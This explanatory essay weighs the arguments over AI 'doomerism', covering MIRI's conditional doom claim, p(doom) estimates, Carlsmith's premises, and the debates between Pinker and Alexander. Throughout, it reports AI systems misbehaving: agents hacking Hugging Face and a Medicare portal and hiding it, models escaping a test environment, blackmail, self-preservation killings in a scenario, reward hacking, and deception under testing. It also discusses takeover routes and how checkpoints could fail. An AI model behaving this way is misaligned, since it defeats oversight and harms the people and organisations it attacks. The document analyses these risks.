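# Do claims that AI disaster is inevitable get in the way of managing AI's risks?

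## Who says AI disaster is inevitable, and what exactly do they claim?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Many researchers expect progress to continue to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might cure diseases and end poverty. It might also pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the worry is about misalignment, which is when an AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. People in the field often express their worry as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

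A small group of writers and researchers say an AI catastrophe is close to certain. Their critics say these claims make AI's risks harder to manage. The two sides often argue about different claims, so it matters who has claimed what.

The argument that an AI with the wrong goals could cause human extinction is at least twenty years old. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the version held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. MIRI expects AI to keep improving past the human level, as it did in the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. *The Problem* argues that an AI this capable will very probably work towards goals, and that these may well differ from the ones its developers wanted,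 because developers train a system on many tasks and see how it behaves rather than writing its goals in by hand. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and with nobody able to switch the system off. People use the same resources and can switch the system off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to push them aside and the ability to do it. It could kill everyone without malice, as a side effect of taking the resources they need to live.

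### Four claims

People who accept some or all of that reasoning draw conclusions of very different strength from it:

1. Disaster is certain whatever people do (the unconditional claim).
2. Disaster is certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods (the conditional claim).
3. Disaster is fairly probable, with odds of perhaps one in ten or more.
4. Disaster is possible, and bad enough to deserve serious attention.

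To believe the unconditional claim is fatalism, since it means that nothing anyone does can change the outcome. If it were true, no precaution would be worth taking. If the conditional claim is true, the obvious remedy is not to build the AI. Someone who thinks disaster is fairly probable has reason to slow down or spend heavily on safety research, while someone who thinks it is only possible may want just some research and some rules.

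A p(doom) on its own does not reveal which of these a person believes. Leaving aside any catastrophe that a weaker AI might cause,

p(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(disaster, if someone builds it).

Two people can have the same p(doom), or estimated probability of AI disaster, for reasons that call for different work. Suppose both put it at 20%. One is certain of disaster once superintelligence exists but sees only a 20% chance that anyone will manage to build it, so she ought to work on keeping that chance low. The other is sure that someone will build it and sees a 20% chance that it goes wrong, so he ought to work on safer methods.

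### Who holds which

The best-known case for near-certainty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if any group anywhere "builds an artificial superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, then, in words quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This claim depends on both whether superintelligence is built and how, and both men think that people can still avoid meeting those conditions. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, notes that they see hope in delay in their fourteenth chapter. Bensinger and colleagues, who include both men, list among their main points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

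Soares gave his own odds in an October 2026 interview. He has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He compared his confidence to that of someone watching an ordinary player face the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who can tell who will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate. In the same conversation he said, "I don't think it's inevitable." If Soares is almost sure that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, then his "more than 50%" is in effect a forecast that people will build it within the decade. The two remarks are consistent because companies and governments could still act differently than he expects.

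Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put his p(doom) above 99%, but on the condition that people create general superintelligence. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he saw no good long-term outcome if they do, and he advises against creating it.

Yudkowsky came closest to the unconditional claim in 2022, when he wrote that "survival is unattainable", a line Lawfare also quotes. But he published it on April Fools' Day, in a post that still urged readers to work for better odds, and three years later he was asking governments to prevent the disaster he had seemed to call unavoidable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, posted in September 2026, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's online name) and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". No prominent figure appears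 to defend the unconditional claim today.

A reader can still conclude that disaster is inevitable by combining claims from different people. MIRI's staff say that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. People at AI companies often say that somebody will build very powerful AI regardless. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls humanity's passage through this stage "both turbulent and inevitable". Anyone who believes MIRI about the danger and the companies about the race would conclude that disaster is certain, but Soares and Amodei both reject that conclusion.

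MIRI's deliberately blunt style adds to the confusion, because people who repeat a blunt conditional claim can easily drop the "if". In his review of the book, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a split among people worried about AI. Incrementalists speak cautiously to keep their standing with universities, industry and government, while MIRI's leaders think the public is tired of hedged messages and might act on a blunt one.

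Alexander himself thinks disaster is fairly probable. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites posts in which Alexander put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity between one in five and one in three, without a date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He fears systems that do not exist yet, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". Bensinger and colleagues record that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times said 10% within twenty years and, in April 2024, more than 50%.

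People who neither work at AI companies nor campaign against them also make such estimates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

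These estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger was estimating the chance that every human being would die within ten years. The survey question also covered a world in which people survive but no longer control anything, and Alexander set no deadline. There is also no record of past cases against which to check personal estimates like these. Pinker called Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

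The mildest of the four claims has the widest support. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares signed it too. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 98%. Critics who treat signing as a prediction of certain doom have misread the signatories. Amodei's essay is typical of the milder views. He regards misalignment as a real risk, denies that it is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", and thinks humanity's odds are good if people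 act carefully.

### How the criticism grew

People were criticizing talk of AI catastrophe years before ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who study the social and legal effects of technology, argued in *Nature* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Pinker warned against fatalism in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The subject became political in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Statement on AI Risk followed two months later, and both drew a backlash.

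Amodei looked back on that period in a January 2026 essay. The essay is mostly a list of AI's dangers, so his criticism carries more weight than it would from someone who sees none. One of his rules for discussing those dangers is to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word narrowly for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and broadly for thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and demanded extreme measures without evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and the issue became polarised. By 2025–2026, he writes, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though real danger was considerably closer.

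Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to Amodei's use of "doomerism" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the word is "clearly used as a slur" to lower the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei without answering their arguments. He says that plain talk about powerful AI is bound to sound like science fiction, and that people who soften it make it easy for others not to listen, as when Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that everyone might die. Mowshowitz also explains the backlash differently. He blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, helped by the passage of time, since people took the fact that nobody had died yet as proof that the worry was overblown. He concedes that his own side made errors, including the 2023 pause letter.

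Amodei presents his account of the backlash as an impression, and Mowshowitz asserts his without documenting it, so neither settles what caused the political swing. Mowshowitz has the better argument about the label. When one word covers both a belief in certain doom and a tone of voice, a critic can refute the belief and dismiss everyone who has the tone. The word's meaning has since broadened further, and Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, uses "AI doomers" for people who argue that the risk of extinction is high, a group that includes Hubinger and perhaps half of the researchers in the 2024 survey.

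### The autumn of 2026

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, after alarming incidents that summer. Gioino recounts that in July about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into real computer systems.

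On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused the two firms of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many say so in private but choose calmer words for the press. He said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel locked in a race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

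Coxon wrote "could" and did not present disaster as inevitable, though many readers thought he was predicting doom. He called himself optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies to limit their pace more workable. He said that preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He also argued against fatalism, urging researchers not to simply get on with their work because "it's happening anyway".

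The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Ough, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

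Suspicion spread about as fast. Parker Thayer, a researcher, noticed that accounts belonging to worried activists had amplified the thread in its first minutes, and that some funders of those activists also hold shares in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, replied by calling the affair a "psy op". Other sceptics thought that the companies were advertising, by implying that a product that might end the world must be powerful. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the danger to humanity a story that the AI industry had imposed.

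Alexander answered in October that independent experts are as worried as company staff, and that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. The 2024 survey supports his first point, since most of its respondents had no AI company to promote. Thayer may well be right about the funding, but who spread the posts has no bearing on whether Coxon was right.

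The cybersecurity writer Zack Korman made a different criticism after an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) argued that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming machine god was making it worse.

On 20 September Alexander, angry at Pinker's social media posts about people who fear AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates before an audience are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any unintended offence but stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous. His first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that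 solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6, OpenAI's recent model, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 was, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He also called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker's second reply, on 23 November, was many times longer than his first and opened with the ending of "AI 2027", a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Four days later, Pinker made his case on Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

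The two men agree on more than their heated exchange suggests. As Robbins points out, both think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it, and oppose a ban. Although this was the year's most public quarrel over "doomerism", neither man believed that disaster was inevitable. Alexander's odds leave humanity a better than even chance.

Three of the critics' charges could still apply to people who make only the conditional claim, or even to those who say only that disaster is fairly probable. Crawford, Calo and Korman argue that talk of extinction takes attention and resources from other AI harms. Pinker's warning about fatalism leads to a second charge, that people who expect disaster lose the will to study how to prevent it, which is one way a false belief in doom could make itself true. The third concerns how much evidence should be required for a halt, meaning a temporary or permanent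 stop to the development of more capable AI. Amodei would want "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" before much more drastic action, and he thinks those who demanded such action earlier lacked the evidence. Harlan Stewart, in a response to the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, says this gets the burden of proof backwards, because the people building the technology should have to show that it will not destroy the world.

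## Can a prediction of certain disaster be tested?

The conditional claim is about a machine that nobody has built, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive building the machine to test it. Checking the claim before then requires an earlier observation that would be different if the claim were false. Some critics say that Yudkowsky and Soares have never named such an observation, and that their certainty therefore gets in the way of understanding the danger.

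The complaint rests on a simple rule about evidence. An observation changes the odds of a hypothesis by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if it is false).

If an observation is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation is not evidence about the claim. Philosophers call a claim unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. Facts that fit such a claim don't support it, because the opposite facts would have fit too. An unfalsifiable claim also can't guide research, because a laboratory choosing between two ways of training a model needs a theory that predicts one will turn out worse.

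In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the prediction of disaster in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't be tested. The three have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that testing it wouldn't require a hostile superintelligence. They say that the book offers parables instead.

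### What today's models show

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution to explain why it would produce unintended goals. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but it produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails because evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which doesn't record what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts all of the network's connections directly. They think training is more like upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

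The book's online appendix offers six pieces of evidence from real systems: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, several models in an invented scenario choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Elon Musk's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT starting to flatter users after an update, and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human (Hitler, for example, was a person) and that such behaviour is rare.

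A theory of "human drives" also fits almost any behaviour, because people have done almost everything, good and bad. And a goal doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that a selfish human with superhuman intelligence could also be a disaster.

The essay makes a stronger argument about good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly, so it would sound that way whatever its goals. Barnett and colleagues liken this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office means to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody trained the coworker to bake. Still, if misconduct by a model makes the alien-drives theory more likely, then good conduct where misconduct was possible must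 make it less likely, if only slightly. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't count six bad episodes as support for the theory while treating years of mostly harmless use as no evidence.

Evidence that has emerged since the critics wrote counts against them. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues said that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (cheating on the measure that scores a model's work). Eight months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and often tried to hide it. By that standard, covert attacks on real organisations now count as plausible risks.

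### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky answers the charge by arguing that an end point can be easier to predict than the route to it. Soares makes the same point with a comparison to chess. Defenders also point out that forecasters can say something useful about the climate in 2100 though they cannot predict the weather two months ahead. Another of their examples is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody knows when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion.

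The examples are sound, so a lack of intermediate predictions does not by itself refute the conditional claim. But each example relies on past observations. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched vast numbers of such atoms decay, and climate scientists have checked their models against data from past decades. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so confidence about one has to come from theory. A theory good enough to justify near-certainty about the outcome ought to predict something surprising about the years before it.

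Another reader in the Forum discussion objected that some arguments are logical rather than empirical. The reader added that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in a weaker model, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial. This is a fair complaint about some critics, who reject arguments for lacking experiments and then dismiss the experiments as artificial, which makes their own optimism unfalsifiable. Still, a valid argument's conclusion is only as certain as its premises. The Lawfare review of the book judged its central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that are still open.

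### Multiplying the steps

A conclusion that needs several things to be true can be much less likely than any of them. If an argument for AI disaster had six independent steps, each with a probability of 80%, the probability that all six were true would be about 26%. At 90% each it would be about 53%, so a person can find every step very likely and still have to regard the whole argument as only slightly more likely than not to hold. For the conclusion to be 95% certain, each step would need a probability of about 99%.

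In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the argument for AI disaster by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. Soares gave quick figures of his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

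| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
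| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. His overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high guesses for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, at least double what he had published thirteen months before.

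The first two premises concern whether anyone could build these systems and would want to. The conditional claim is about what happens if they are built, so its truth depends on the other four premises. Multiplying the probabilities of those four gives about 10% on Carlsmith's figures and 81% on Soares's. These products only roughly match the conditional claim, because Carlsmith's systems could fall short of superintelligence. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over how hard it is to make a safe system and whether a trillion-dollar accident would grow into a total loss of control.

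Soares thinks the method itself pushed Carlsmith's answer down, an error MIRI's researchers call the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably unsure give each step a probability near one half, and six such steps multiply to about 1 in 64, whatever the subject. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee for president, and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. Silver's stages were not independent, because whatever helped Trump pass the early ones was likely to help him pass the rest.

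Dependence between steps can greatly change the chance of all six. Suppose the probability of each step depends on one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control an AI's goals. If control is hard, each step has a probability of 0.98, and if it is easy, 0.62. If the two cases are equally likely, each step still averages 0.8, but the chance of all six is 0.47 instead of 0.26. Even so, six things together can never be more probable than the least probable of them, so a person who gives any one step 0.8 cannot reach 95% through this chain.

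Soares also points out that survival can be presented as a chain of steps. Suppose someone thinks that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then only 22.5%. Any outcome that a writer breaks into steps will tend to look unlikely. Carlsmith answered that some predictions really are chains, such as a forecast that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying the probabilities is the right response to such a forecast, but it takes skill to find the steps that an outcome truly needs.

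There may also be several routes to catastrophe. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made this point in response to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misalignment. Bentham's Bulldog found even that alarming, since it meant a misaligned AI was more likely to kill his readers than a car accident was. Harms named routes that the five stages left out, among them people using an obedient AI to make a bioweapon, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and AIs gradually outcompeting people. If three independent routes each had a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 66%. But counting many possible routes can inflate an estimate as easily as multiplying many stages can shrink it. Harms gives the example of someone who carelessly assigns humanity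 a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

This arithmetic shows how confident a person must be at every stage, or how many separate routes to disaster there must be, to reach near-certainty about the conditional claim. It doesn't refute that near-certainty. Harms says that MIRI's pessimism comes from years of looking hard for solutions and not finding any, and he concedes that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is making an error. Outsiders can't inspect those years of failure as they could an experiment, so they have good reason to be less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares are.

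### Could people step in along the way?

At every step towards disaster, somebody might prevent the next one. Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one. Other sceptics argue that until the whole economy ran without people, a superintelligence would need them to supply it with energy and chips, and they could keep weapons out of its reach or switch it off.

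Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument and find it weak for any checkpoint after superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money on the financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems, and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think a checkpoint before superintelligence exists is more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate in not building it. They doubt that people will do either. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not foresee, tools for looking inside a model can mislead, and no leading company joined the pause that the 2023 open letter asked for.

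Their conclusion about the later checkpoints follows partly from the definition of superintelligence, since a machine that is better at nearly everything is also better at escaping. But real systems may stay below that level for a long time. Barnett and colleagues point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, where people can see problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can learn only from systems too weak to take over, and that what they learn must then work on the first try with a system strong enough to do so.

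Much therefore depends on how long the middle stage lasts and how people use it. Soares thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He says Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet governments have still not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he thinks an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke research bans and even threats of war. He cites the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters.

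Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity and that any mind has to learn by experiment. Both points bear on how long this stage would last. Alexander defends a modest version of the single-quantity view. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Successive AI models show the same pattern. Those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without training aimed at those skills. Alexander accepts that progress will level off one day but sees no reason why it should do so just short of the human level.

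Alexander has the better argument on whether AI can overtake people. But a correlation between skills does not show that thinking can replace experiments. An AI that has to wait for cells to grow or for test parts to break would advance more slowly in biology and engineering than in mathematics, and people would have more time to notice that something was wrong.

The two sides want the same thing at the earliest checkpoint. Pinker's remedy is not to build the dangerous machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same. Harms describes MIRI's position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

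### From superintelligence to extinction

Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even if the machine existed and would be better off without people, nobody has shown how it would kill every one of them. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually and credits the book with getting people to take AI's risks seriously. But he finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing, and he thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

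In the book's main story, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but later causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people then ask the AI to cure. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* defends the story as one illustration among many. On this view, the smartest entity around would have plenty of ways to win, including some that no human has thought of.

That may be so, but it is another prediction of an outcome with no account of how it would happen, and there is even less evidence to check this one against. Killing the last person on a remote island is a different problem from killing most people in cities. Even Carlsmith told Soares that without nanotechnology or engineered diseases, it is harder to describe how an AI would win. Marcus's objection therefore substantially weakens the claim that "everyone dies". It weakens the case for existential risk much less, because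 that case does not depend on extinction. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires an AI to take power from nearly everyone, many of whom could survive.

### Whose predictions have held up?

With no past disasters to go by, each side points to what the other has said about AI's progress. Pinker's record is poor. According to Alexander, Pinker already doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 stopped making them. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. An OpenAI model slightly beyond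 GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Yudkowsky and Soares made different mistakes, according to Barnett and colleagues. They did not foresee language models or predict that AI with today's command of language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. These mistakes matter more than Pinker's for judging the conditional claim, because that claim depends on what AIs will want as well as what they can do.

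The dates in "AI 2027" are easier to check. When it was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though Pinker notes that their medians, the dates by which they saw even odds, were somewhat later. The disaster in the story comes in 2030. The authors then moved their forecasts later, until even the one who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the update's authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Forecasts that move later by years and back again within twenty months deserve wide error bars, but they can be tested, and it will soon be possible to check the latest one.

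The main evidence for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

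A year earlier, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, had argued that nobody had observed any link in the chain from self-improving AI to catastrophe. He saw smooth progress with no acceleration, at a rising cost. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The fall in MMLU gains proves little, because gains on a test with a maximum score have to shrink as models approach it. METR's estimate undermines the rest of that argument. El Louadi could still reply that he was asking for evidence of AI that improves itself without people, which METR did not report. Faster progress also isn't evidence of what goals a superintelligence would have, though it mostly reduces the time available to find out.

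### What would raise or lower confidence

Observations of ordinary models could still shift a fair-minded person's views on the two points where Carlsmith and Soares differ most. One is how hard it is to make safe systems. Confidence in the conditional claim should rise if misconduct that developers train against becomes more common, or better hidden, as models grow more capable. It should fall if failures keep getting rarer over several generations of models in situations the training did not cover. El Louadi says catastrophic failure rates have already dropped by orders of magnitude year after year. That would be important evidence, but he gives no measurements.

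We can judge whether accidents would grow into a total loss of control by watching how well each fix lasts. If people contain a series of serious incidents, and their fixes keep working in the next, stronger model, that would favour Barnett and colleagues. Fixes that fail as soon as models improve would favour Soares, as would a sudden jump in ability that leaves no time to try any. The break-in at Hugging Face is an early case. If similar attacks recur in 2027 despite developers' efforts to prevent them, the case for worry will be stronger.

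Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well in it whatever its goals. Researchers would then learn very little from a clean result. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions, in which the model cares about what happens after its release, gains enough by being released, and escapes detection by people looking for exactly this. Better methods of reading a model's goals from its internal workings would help, once researchers could show that those methods were reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares could also answer the charge of unfalsifiability directly by saying, before the next generation of models arrives, which results would make them less sure.

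## Does talk of extinction draw attention from likelier AI dangers?

Warnings of extinction that nobody can yet test might still do harm today if they lead people to neglect other problems. Crawford, Calo and Korman make this charge, known as the distraction argument. It assumes that other dangers are more likely than extinction and that talk of extinction diverts attention from them. Each premise needs its own evidence, because a likely danger might get plenty of attention however much people talk about extinction.

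### The dangers critics have in mind

Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch argued in 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention from misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy, according to Swoboda and colleagues. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and military AI to the list. Other critics point to fraud, security failures, surveillance, chatbots that harm vulnerable users, and the growing power of a few companies.

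Most of these dangers have already happened to somebody, and nobody disputes that they are likelier than extinction. But that agreement settles little, because they vary widely in severity, from a wrongly refused loan to a crippled power grid.

Some of the dangers that critics emphasise are also very large. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They thought 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if everyone carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even if people took practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These catastrophes may fall far short of extinction, since a single very destructive hurricane can cost $100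 billion, but they are far worse than a biased hiring tool. A debate limited to present harms and the end of the world leaves them out.

Specialists do not divide neatly into those who worry about extinction and those who worry about likelier dangers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in the summer of 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and in most extinction scenarios that automation leads to superintelligence. Yet the concerns they raised most often were concentrated power and progress speeding up out of public view, which many critics of "doomers" share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review led by Yoshua Bengio, also cites both a paper on analysing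 incidents with AI agents and a RAND study of extinction.

### The breach of a Medicare portal

Korman's example of a mundane danger is the OpenAI agent that broke into a portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

On 18 June 2026, early on the 19th in Australia, the agent was researching medical spending during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then found a way to make the server of Medicare's statistics website run its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote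 a small test file to the server.

The direct damage seems slight. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate health figures and internal file names. It was still believed to be the first time an AI agent had hacked a government website.

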